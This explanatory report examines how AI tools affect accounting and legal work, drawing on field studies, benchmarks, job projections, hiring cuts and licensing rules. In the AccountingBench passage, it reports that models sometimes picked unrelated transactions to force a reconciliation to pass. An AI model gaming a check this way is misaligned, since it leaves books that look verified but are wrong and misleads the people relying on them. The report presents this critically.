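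Large companies can already buy agents for most of these steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one that calculates accruals from business rules, past patterns and the month's cut-off date. Others match invoices between companies in the same group, resolve differences between goods received and invoices received, and review account balances for completeness. The list gives no error rates.

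Finally, an accountant compares the month with February and with the budget. She will probably catch the $12,000 because software costs have jumped. A $300 mistake won't stand out. If it recurs every month, it will look normal next to the month before, and a program that learns its coding from past entries will use the accepted mistake as an example. The close is weakest at catching these small, recurring mistakes. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so any mistake the review misses stays in the books until someone looks for it.

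Software companies now sell systems that cover the whole chain of bookkeeping work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Firms Need an AI 'Apprenticeship Ledger'* describes Ramp Stack, a system for accounting firms that automates coding, reconciliation and journal entries and keeps its decisions open to review. Rillet, another vendor, processes transactions as they arrive, so the books are always nearly closed and staff review them throughout the month. a16z's *Month-End Is Now Just Another Day* draws on 56 companies that use Rillet. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Rillet, acknowledges that these early adopters are not a random sample. Spreading the review over the month should help, but it doesn't supply context that the software lacks, such as a rush order.

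### Accountants who use AI

*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, provides the most detailed field evidence on what happens when accountants use AI accounting software. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, using data from a company that makes such software. The software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the survey asked for a full account of three consecutive working weeks, including clients seen, billable hours and time spent on each kind of task.

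The differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not were large:

- They supported 55% more clients a week and reported 21% more billable hours.
- They spent about 8.5% less of their time on data entry and moved it to work such as client communication and quality checks. CFO Brew (2025) translates this into as much as 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week.
- They finished the monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, usually within about two weeks of the end of the month.
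- Their ledgers used 12% more distinct accounts, which Choi and Xie take as a sign of more detailed reporting.

Three and a half hours a week is far too little time to look after 55% more clients. With only 21% more billable hours, an AI user spends about 22% less billable time on each client. The software may save that much time, or the accountants who adopted AI may already have had simpler clients or been more efficient.

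Choi and Xie can't fully separate these explanations, because the accountants and firms chose whether to use AI. The sample is also unusual. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reports that nine of the 277 worked for a partner firm and nearly all the others used its software. Only about a tenth of the sample, some 28 people, used AI in their daily routine. Choi and Xie added an experiment to test cause and effect, but their published results from it are preliminary and mostly concern AI errors.

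The gain in detail is also somewhat doubtful, because a more detailed ledger isn't necessarily more accurate. An accountant who splits freight costs across eight accounts produces a more detailed ledger than one who uses two, even if she puts half the items in the wrong accounts. The faster close is the most believable of the gains, because it is measured by a date and the software automates the steps of a close.

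The study's findings on errors are more worrying than its averages. The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain, and gained less as a result. So the review at the end of the close works to the extent that the reviewer could have done the close herself. In the survey, 62% of accountants worried about errors in AI-generated reports, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

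The software Choi and Xie studied predates capable agents. Newer evidence on how quickly companies close their books comes mostly from vendors and their investors, who have an obvious interest in the results. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using agents that post entries on their own.

### A year of books without an accountant

In 2025 the accounting software start-up Penrose built AccountingBench, a test in which a model closes a real software company's books each month for a year without an accountant's help. The best models of the time, Claude 4 and Grok 4, stayed within about 5% of the figures in the books kept by a human accountant for the first few months, but their errors passed 15% later in the year. Other models failed to complete a single month.

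The errors grew in part because, when a balance did not reconcile, a model sometimes picked unrelated transactions that happened to fill the gap, and the check passed. A human bookkeeper who did this would be committing something close to fraud. It also defeats the purpose of the reconciliation, since the next month starts from a balance that looks verified but may not be correct.

Those models are several generations old, and today's would do better. But closing the books is still more like the multi-file freelance projects that agents do badly on than like the single documents in GDPval, because all its parts have to agree with each other.

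*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness outside accounting by having twelve models run a simulated start-up for a year, with three runs per model. The models managed employees, chose contracts and tried to stay profitable over hundreds of turns, and the consequences of poor decisions compounded. The simulation cut off older text, so a model could keep information only by writing it on a scratchpad. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Failure to spot hostile clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies.

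A ledger is a permanent record of amounts, dates and accounts, but it usually doesn't show why someone treated an item as they did. A bookkeeping agent that sees a furniture maker's $11,000 prepayment in September may wrongly change the entry unless a note explains it. Human accountants keep working papers for this purpose, and an agent would need to do the same.

### Tax returns and advice

Tax software has done the arithmetic on returns for decades, while preparers collect documents, work out what they mean and decide which rules apply. In 2025 the tax software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, which tests whether language models can calculate complete American federal returns from a client's data. The best model got fewer than a third of them right, even though the sample left out the harder cases. This is limited evidence against AI in tax work, since a sensible firm would have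 the model read the documents and pass the numbers to an ordinary tax program. A paid preparer in the United States must sign the return and can face penalties for it, and the taxpayer remains liable for the tax.

Choi and Xie and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) all expect accountants to shift toward advisory work. BLS expects AI and blockchain to automate some routine tasks, such as data entry, without reducing overall demand for accountants, and expects their advisory and analytical work to become more prominent.

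It is unclear how much more advice clients want to buy from accountants. If every American accountant moved 8.5% of their time out of data entry, that would free up the equivalent of about 136,000 full-time accountants, more than the 79,400 jobs that BLS projects the occupation will add in ten years. If clients don't buy that much more advice, and employers can't use the time for checking, firms will eventually need fewer accountants than the projection assumes. But many small businesses get almost no advice from their accountants, and some would surely take it if it came with the monthly statements.

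### Audit testing

An external auditor checks financial statements that someone else prepared. If a company issued 50,000 invoices in a year, the auditor traditionally picks a sample of perhaps 60 and traces each one to an order, a delivery note and a payment. Software can run a version of this test on all 50,000. But if it flags 1% of them as odd, the auditor has 500 invoices to explain, and she can't dismiss any of them just because most are probably harmless. AI saves time in testing only if it also helps to resolve these exceptions, for instance by finding the delivery record that explains a late payment.

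Audit firms began investing in AI well before language models. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) measured this investment by counting AI specialists in more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest American audit firms. A firm with one standard deviation more AI investment was 5% less likely to have to restate a client's accounts, and its fees were 0.9% lower. It had 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

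This remains the clearest sign of displacement in auditing. The job losses came after a delay, so a study that ended after a year or two would have found better audits and no job losses. But the firms chose how much to invest, and those that bought AI may also have been reorganising in other ways that cut jobs.

Researchers have since studied individual offices instead of whole firms, using more than 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 American audit firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared offices that had hired AI staff with offices that had not and found no sign that AI was replacing auditors. The two results may be compatible. Fedyk and colleagues found that firms concentrate their AI specialists in a few places, so a tool built in one office may reduce the need for auditors in another, which a comparison between offices would miss. Neither study covers generative AI.

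### Who signs, and what counts as evidence

American law requires any accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to be a certified public accountant (CPA). State boards license people who pass a national exam and meet other conditions. These have usually included 150 semester hours of university courses, 30 more than an ordinary bachelor's degree, but more than a dozen states passed laws in 2025 that let candidates substitute work experience for the extra courses.

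In the United States, the audit firm signs a listed company's audit report in its own name and must separately disclose the name of the partner in charge. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires an individual, the senior statutory auditor, to sign in his or her own name on behalf of the firm. In both countries the company's directors or executives remain responsible for the accounts. An AI system can't hold an audit licence, and a client would gain nothing by suing one.

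The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, has not banned AI from audits, but its ordinary rules still apply. Evidence has to be relevant and reliable whatever tool produced it. If a model summarises a lease, the lease is the evidence, and the auditor needs to be able to go back to it. In 2024 the PCAOB changed its standards for audits that use software to analyse electronic data. The new wording sets out what auditors must do with items the software picks out for investigation, and requires them to consider whether electronic records passed on by the client are reliable. The changes apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first meet them in their 2026 audits.

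In 2024, PCAOB staff asked audit firms how they used generative AI. The firms said they used it mainly for administrative work and research, and that the person using the tool remained responsible for the result. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits and a review of the six largest firms. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

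A blockchain ledger would not remove the need for an auditor's signature, because it can stop people from changing an entry but not from recording a false one.

The requirement for a licensed accountant's signature protects only some accounting jobs. In 2024, 23% of American accountants and auditors worked in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms. Most of the rest work inside companies and governments, where they prepare accounts that someone else will sign. No law requires a licensed person to code an invoice or post an accrual. Even in audit firms, the partner who signs relies on juniors to do the testing, and could rely on fewer of them if software did some of it.

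### Jobs in accounting

BLS published new projections in August 2026, and they pull the two accounting occupations apart.

| Occupation (United States) | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Projected change | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,200 | 1,674,600 | +79,400 (+5.0%) | $83,680 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −85,600 (−5.6%) | $50,670 |

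BLS projects that accountants and clerks together will lose 6,200 jobs in a decade, which is almost none. In effect, it expects about the same number of people to do the country's accounts, with more accountants and fewer clerks. It projects fewer clerks because software has automated many of their tasks, so fewer people can do the same work. It expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis, which would make their jobs more like accountants' jobs.

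BLS projects that the number of clerk jobs will fall by about 8,600 a year, far fewer than the 144,100 openings expected each year as people retire or change occupation. Employers could therefore shrink the occupation that much without dismissing anybody. Clerks' median pay rose by 3% between 2024 and 2025, the same as for all workers, while accountants' pay rose by 2.4%.

BLS is slightly more optimistic about accountants than in its previous round, when it projected growth of 72,800 jobs, or 4.6%, between 2024 and 2034. But both rounds assume that technology advances at its historical pace. If AI agents can reliably do the whole monthly close, the projected 5.6% fall in clerks' jobs is probably far too small. The projection for accountants is harder to judge, because cheaper bookkeeping could lead small companies to buy more accounting.

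Most of the jobs that American public accounting firms have added in recent years went to people who are not accountants or auditors. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that the firms added 88,100 jobs between 2021 and 2025, a rise of 8.8%. Only 3,930 of these went to accountants and auditors, whose numbers rose by 1.2%. The firms hired far more people in sales, finance, technology and project management. As a result, accountants and auditors fell from 32.6% of staff to 30.3%. If they had kept their share, the firms would now employ about 25,000 more of them.

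The change began too early for AI to explain all of it. The period starts before ChatGPT existed, and firms took time to make serious use of it.

### Graduate hiring at the largest firms

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) train a large share of new accountants in both Britain and the United States. Newspapers reported in 2025 that all four had cut their latest graduate intakes in Britain, KPMG by about 30%, Deloitte by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%. PwC's British firm then cut its intake of graduates and school leavers from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025. Marco Amitrano, who leads the firm, said that AI was changing the roles but gave the slow economy as the main reason for the cut.

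In August 2025 Business Insider reported on an internal presentation showing that PwC's American firm planned to hire about a third fewer entry-level staff by 2028, including 39% fewer in audit. PwC attributed the cuts to the pace of technological change and low staff turnover. Later that year its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, dropped a 2021 promise to add 100,000 employees in five years and said the firm might not need as many people now that it had AI. These are plans and explanations from a company that also sells advice on AI, so they are weak evidence of AI's actual effect on hiring.

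Weak demand for consulting explains a good part of the British cuts. The firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, expecting the consulting boom to continue. When it faded, fewer employees left for other jobs, and the firms had fewer places for newcomers. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits AI, because the first cuts applied to graduates who started in 2024, when language models could draft a memo but not carry out a whole audit test. But weak demand for consulting doesn't explain why PwC's American firm planned its steepest cuts in audit, which companies have to buy even in bad years.

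Offshoring probably also affects accounting employment in the United States and Britain, because the large firms have moved routine audit and tax jobs to their own centres in countries such as India. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of AI, since both can replace the same onshore work. Once a firm has described a reconciliation precisely enough to send it to Bangalore, it has also written most of the instructions for an AI agent. Some of the offshore jobs may therefore be more exposed to automation than those that remain onshore.

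Accounting firms have complained for years about a shortage of new CPAs. A shortage should make firms pay more. Accountants' pay in American public accounting firms rose by 11.1% between 2021 and 2025, according to CPA Trendlines, while consumer prices rose by about 19%, so their real pay fell by roughly 7%. The firms may well lack licensed people with several years' experience, but a fall in real pay is not a sign that they were competing hard for accountants in general.

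Student numbers are also recovering. Undergraduate enrolment in accounting rose by about 12% in a year to 267,278 in autumn 2024, according to Vault, a careers publisher, though graduate enrolment fell by 2.8%. Many of those undergraduates are applying for jobs in 2026 and 2027, when PwC in particular plans to hire fewer graduates.

AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the planned American cuts, but at most a minor cause of the first British ones. It has probably caused a larger share of cuts since then. Stanford payroll data cited by CPA Practice Advisor also suggest this, though they cover many occupations besides accounting. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% behind that of their peers in less exposed ones.

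Cutting junior posts removes the training that produces experienced accountants, a loss that won't appear in any firm's accounts for some years. Choi and Xie found that experienced accountants gain most from AI. These accountants learned to question doubtful entries by coding and reconciling thousands of entries. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* asks how new accountants will get that experience. Firms could pay juniors to do closes by hand as training, much as pilots practise landing without the autopilot, but clients will not want to pay for the hours. If firms don't do this, the partners who sign audits in the late 2030s will come from a smaller group, and fewer of them will have done the underlying work themselves.

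## Law

A lawyer has no outside record to check a contract against, the way an accountant can check a ledger against a bank statement. A contract that lacks an important clause still reads well, and the client may not discover the gap for years. Someone who knows what the contract should contain has to read it, so the time AI saves a lawyer depends largely on how much of the AI's work she has to reread.

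American law firms have adopted generative AI quickly. In 2026, 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers reported that they had fully implemented it in several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share was 56%. These figures are self-reported, and a firm can call a tool fully implemented even if half its lawyers never use it.

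### Lawyers, paralegals and their tasks

| Work | Who mostly does it | What generative AI does | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Junior lawyers, paralegals | Finds and summarises cases and statutes | Invented or misread cases |
| Document review | Paralegals, junior lawyers | Sorts, searches and summarises large sets of files | Relevant documents it misses |
| Drafting | Junior lawyers, paralegals for standard forms | Writes first drafts of contracts, letters and briefs | Errors that read well |
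| Negotiation | Experienced lawyers | Suggests replies and compromises | Knowing what the client would give up |
| Advice | Lawyers | Answers general questions, drafts memos | Licensing rules, facts the client leaves out |
| Appearing in court | Lawyers | Prepares outlines and questions | Courts do not let software represent anyone |

Document review was partly automated long before ChatGPT. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or not, and a program ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. A federal judge in New York approved the method in 2012. Smart contracts and blockchain land registers could affect payments and property transfers, but they don't affect most of the work in the table.

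Most paralegal work falls in the first three rows. BLS's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists gathering facts, researching laws, organising files, drafting documents, filing papers at court and arranging interviews with witnesses. In most states a paralegal can't advise clients independently or argue in court, and a lawyer must supervise the work and answer for it. American bar rules treat AI similarly, as an assistant whose output a lawyer must supervise. A model can therefore take over a paralegal's tasks without any change in the law, which supports the BLS view that AI will affect paralegals more than lawyers. A paralegal with a good model could also take over work now given to junior lawyers.

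### One contract review

A chain of dental clinics wants to buy booking software for $60,000 a year, and the supplier has sent its standard contract of 30 pages and four schedules. The clinics' lawyer has a playbook, a list of the terms her client will accept. It requires the supplier to accept liability for at least two years' fees ($120,000), and unlimited liability if it leaks patients' data.

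1. **Upload.** The lawyer gives the contract and the playbook to the AI tool. She has to know beforehand whether the tool's provider keeps files confidential. She also has to check that all four schedules are there, because the tool may review an incomplete contract without complaint.

2. **Extraction.** The model splits the contract into clauses and labels them by subject, such as payment, termination and liability. Models do this quickly and well, although a bad scan can lose a line.

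3. **Comparison.** Clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to twice the annual "Charges", which seems to satisfy the playbook. But Schedule 2 defines the Charges as the annual support fee, which is only $6,000, so the limit is $12,000. A good current model will usually follow the definition. The lawyer should still trace it herself, because this is where the most money is at stake.

The contract has no clause about data leaks, so the $12,000 limit applies to those too. A tool that only marks up the existing text will miss this. To catch it, a tool has to check the contract for each item in the playbook.

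4. **Redlining.** The model proposes edits, which lawyers call redlines. It might widen the definition of Charges to include the licence fee, which would raise the liability limit to $132,000. But if the clause on late payment uses the same word, the edit would also raise the interest that the clinics owe when they pay late. A narrower edit to clause 14 avoids this.

5. **Negotiation.** The supplier refuses unlimited liability and offers $500,000 for data leaks. The model can draft a reply. Whether the offer is good enough depends on how many patients the clinics have, what their insurance covers and how much they want this supplier, so the lawyer calls the client.

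6. **Approval.** The lawyer tells the client that the contract is acceptable, and a manager signs it. If the lawyer missed the definition in Schedule 2, the client can sue her for negligence. Suppliers of legal software usually exclude that kind of liability in their own terms.

AI products for legal work are now common. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth large AI company in five months to build one. Microsoft's product has more than 20 legal functions, including contract review, drafting and tracking each side's obligations.

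Discover's *Robolawyers Are As Good As Humans, Say Researchers* describes an older test on procurement contracts in which the fastest language model took less than a minute per review and junior lawyers took 56 minutes. The best models were as good as the juniors at identifying legal issues and slightly worse at finding the relevant passages. But the clinics' lawyer must either trust the tool to have missed nothing or reread all 30 pages, in which case she saves little besides some typing. Practitioners seem to see this as the main problem. In a survey reported by LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% of respondents said easier checking would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy.

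### Trials with law students

Accounting has little experimental evidence on AI, but law has several randomised trials. In the earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4, and their work was graded without knowledge of who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their legal analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

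Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, results first released in 2025) with 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which plans its answer before writing it. Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Each student did six assignments, two without AI and two with each tool. These included a client email, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and a non-disclosure agreement.

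LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the main results, compared with working without AI:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, where significant | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Gain in productivity | 34% to 140% | 38% to 115% |
| Hallucinations (invented material) | 11 | 3 |

The productivity figures, which combine quality with speed, look too high. Work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is a 78% gain, well short of 140%. A few students who finished very quickly may have pulled up the average. The published article gives a slightly narrower range of 50% to 130%.

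The students used each tool on at most 254 assignments, so hallucinations appeared in about 4% of assignments done with o1-preview and 1% of those done with Vincent AI, or less if some assignments had several. These rates are low for a classroom exercise but too high for court filings, where a single invented case can lead to a fine.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professional style. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the trial. One assignment is weak evidence, but many vendors are selling tools for contract work. Two law firms and the two universities funded Schwarcz and colleagues, while the makers of the tools contributed only free access. Both tools are now about two years old.

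Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a trial from April 2026 that tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about 100 students a sequence of tasks on an obscure part of property law. The students had 75 minutes to combine five sources into a summary of a legal rule, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, they all took a ten-minute closed-book quiz and spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their answers to the client's problem with Gemini.

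Students who used AI for a summary did that task 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on a client's problem, which all the students worked on without AI. Using AI did not reduce the students' understanding, although the researchers had expected it to. But the students could consult their own summaries while working on the client's problem, so the AI group's better summaries could explain its later advantage without any improvement in reasoning.

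In the last task, AI tended to improve weak drafts and sometimes made strong ones worse. Some of this is probably chance, because drafts that score unusually well the first time tend to score lower the second time, with or without AI. The 20-minute limit probably contributed to the lower scores too.

Document review has the clearest positive result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool on debt cases in which the person sued never replied, so the creditor wins by default if its papers are in order. People who used the tool to check the papers were faster and more accurate. The tool shows its reasons through highlights and citations, which may matter a good deal. In an earlier trial with 206 law students, AI highlighting of complaints cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlights take readers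 straight to the original text, so they don't have to check a summary against it.

### A trial with patent lawyers

Students are a poor substitute for experienced lawyers in studies of how AI affects legal work. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, some of whom were randomly assigned a specialised AI drafting tool. According to the trial registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), each lawyer used an inventor's notes and drawings to write five to eight claims (the sentences that define what a patent protects) and a detailed description, then corrected two sample drafts. Independent experts scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

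*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better with AI after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. A gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the unaided group to about its 65th percentile. That is useful but modest, and much smaller than the gap between a junior lawyer and a partner.

After 90 days, everyone also corrected drafts without AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak ones among them.

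The trial is too small to conclude that AI teaches experienced lawyers but not beginners. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the control group, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper. With groups of 7 and 17, chance alone would typically shift the difference between them by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is as large as the gain among the senior lawyers, so the juniors may have learned just as much.

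Google also funded the trial and built the tool, the firms already drafted patents for Google, and 42 of the 133 lawyers did not complete every stage. The registration lists Google's "product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the control group. Nobody has shown that any of this changed the results, but an independent replication would be useful.

### Legal AI tools against lawyers

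The best-known independent comparison is *VLAIR*, by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. In October 2025 the company put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. All four AI products beat the lawyers overall and scored within four points of one another (Legaltech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), so a general chatbot did nearly as well as software built for law firms.

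Legal Cheek, a British legal news site, reports appropriateness scores of 70% for the legal products, 67% for ChatGPT and 60% for the lawyers. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten question types, by an average of nine points. These questions mostly needed judgement about context or involved the law of several states.

The largest vendors are missing from the published results. At least one took part but then declined to have its scores published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors are more likely to withdraw when they do badly, so the published products may look better than the market as a whole. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that in an earlier Vals study, from February 2025, lawyers scored 70.1% on searching company filings and the only AI product to attempt the task scored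 55.2%. AI agents have since become much better at tasks like this that take many steps.

Law professors also seem to prefer AI's answers. In Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then compared unlabelled answers in pairs. They preferred AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and marked 3.5% of AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

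Like GDPval, these tests use complete questions and grade the written answers, but clients seldom arrive with a complete question. In November 2026 Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of how well 23 models serve as a first guide for people with civil legal problems such as debts or evictions. The models explained the law fairly well but met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for sending people to the right local service, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*.

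### Invented citations

American lawyers support an argument by citing earlier cases, each by its name, volume and page. A language model generates text that resembles its training text, so it can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. It can also attach a false quotation to a real case, or cite a real case for something the court never decided. The last error is the hardest to catch, because a search for the case will find it.

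In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The problem of fabricated citations has grown every year since, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained them by June 2026. That number is tiny next to the tens of millions of cases American courts handle each year, but it includes only the filings that somebody caught. Many come from people who represent themselves, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes such errors in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

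Specialised tools have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of commercial research tools that look up real sources. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations, but the tools evaluated hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, against at least 58% for general models. Those figures are from 2024, but newer models have not always been better. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that in a test by a public defenders' office in New Jersey, 66 of 100 answers from Google's NotebookLM had problems, even though it had relevant briefs to work from.

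Another AI can check the citations and catch most errors, but it may also raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55%, which implies that only about 41% of its alarms were correct. A lawyer who used it would miss about one error in six and spend more than half of her checking time on citations that were fine. Newer models are probably better, but the lawyer still can't know which errors they missed.

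Courts have mostly applied existing rules to lawyers' use of AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her arguments are supported by existing law or a serious case for changing it. Blaming the software has not worked as a defence. Judges have fined lawyers, ordered them to pay the other side's costs and referred them to the bar for discipline. A Colorado lawyer temporarily lost his licence, and Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

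Several states want to spell out the duty to check citations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would make anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of court decisions. The US Patent and Trademark Office similarly reminded practitioners in 2024 that they must check whatever they submit.

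### Who may sell legal services

Every American state prohibits practising law for others without a licence, though the states define legal practice differently. People may handle their own cases, and no general rule requires a company to have a lawyer read its contracts. The dental chain's office manager could upload the supplier's contract to a chatbot, accept the suggested edits and sign without anyone breaking a rule. Contract work inside companies is therefore much less protected from automation than litigation, since companies generally can't go to court without a lawyer.

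The rules mostly restrict software companies that claim to replace lawyers. DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of making claims it had never tested. Regulators have taken little action against general chatbots, which answer legal questions with a disclaimer.

Nearly every state also forbids people who are not lawyers to own a share of a law firm. This keeps out the investors and technology companies most likely to build a firm around AI. The exceptions are few:

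- **Arizona** dropped its ban in 2021 and licenses firms with outside owners. There are now more than 100, including one that KPMG opened in 2025.
- **Utah** has run an experiment since 2020 in which the state supreme court may authorise firms with outside owners, and services in which software or non-lawyers give legal help. It is due to end in 2027.
- **Washington State** approved a similar pilot in December 2024.
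- **Washington, D.C.** has long let non-lawyers who work in a firm become partners, but does not admit passive investors.

Arizona's reform changed who can own a law firm, but licensed lawyers must still take responsibility for the firm's legal work. Utah goes further because it can authorise the legal service itself. Other states are pushing back, and in 2025 California passed a law that restricts its lawyers from sharing fees with firms that have Arizona-style ownership.

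England and Wales have allowed non-lawyers to own law firms for more than a decade. In 2025 their solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Its system is not allowed to suggest case law, which avoids the risk of invented citations, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. This seems a sensible pattern for routine claims, because it automates nearly all the work while solicitors still sign it off.

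### Jobs, pay and graduates

The American legal services industry employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, close to its record and some 20,800 (1.7%) more than a year earlier, according to *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026). The figure includes secretaries and paralegals as well as lawyers, but not lawyers who work for governments or for companies in other industries. The total could therefore rise even while jobs shifted from support staff to lawyers.

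BLS projected in August 2026 that employment in legal occupations would grow about as fast as the average for all occupations between 2025 and 2035, with about 82,600 openings a year. That growth may be uneven. In its previous projections, BLS expected the number of lawyers to grow by about 4% between 2024 and 2034, but paralegals to gain only 600 jobs on a base of 376,200. It expected AI to make paralegals more efficient at research and document preparation, which may reduce demand for them.

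Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median pay of lawyers rose by 5.6%, from $151,160 to $159,670, while that of paralegals rose by 3.1%, from $61,010 to $62,890. One year of data isn't enough to show that AI caused the difference, and the increase for paralegals was about the same as the 3% rise for all workers.

New graduates are doing well too. The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of the class of 2024 had work about ten months after graduation, the highest rate it had recorded. But this rate responds slowly to changes in demand. Large American firms recruit most of their new lawyers through summer jobs and make those offers about two years before the students graduate, so they chose many of their recruits from the class of 2024 before ChatGPT existed. If firms started to want fewer juniors in 2026, the employment figures would not fully show it until the class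 of 2028 reported its results in 2029.

### Cuts that firms have blamed on AI

A few large firms have cited AI when cutting jobs. In November 2025 Clifford Chance, one of the biggest London firms, said it would cut about 10% of its London business services staff, roughly 50 jobs, and gave greater use of AI as one reason. It was also moving work to cheaper offices abroad. In February 2026 Baker McKenzie announced a global cut of 600 to 1,000 business services jobs and also named AI among its reasons.

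Business services means finance, marketing, IT, human resources and secretarial work. Neither firm said it was cutting lawyers because of AI, so these announcements are evidence about office support jobs in law firms. Even the larger cut, spread across the world, is small next to the 20,800 jobs that the American legal industry added in a year. Mehta reports that McDermott Will & Schulte and A&O Shearman, both formed by recent mergers, attributed their own recent cuts to reorganisation.

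Measured displacement of lawyers is close to zero so far, at least in the American totals. The evidence on paralegals is thinner because the monthly industry figures don't separate them from other workers, and firms that cut support staff seldom publish how many of those cut were paralegals.

### The billable hour

Because many law firms charge by the hour, they have less incentive to save time than accountants on monthly fees. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an AI agent for legal work, estimates that a matter of average complexity takes a lawyer 12.6 hours and the agent roughly ten minutes. At $349 an hour, the lawyer's bill would be about $4,400. The agent's developers say its work still needs review before a lawyer can release it.

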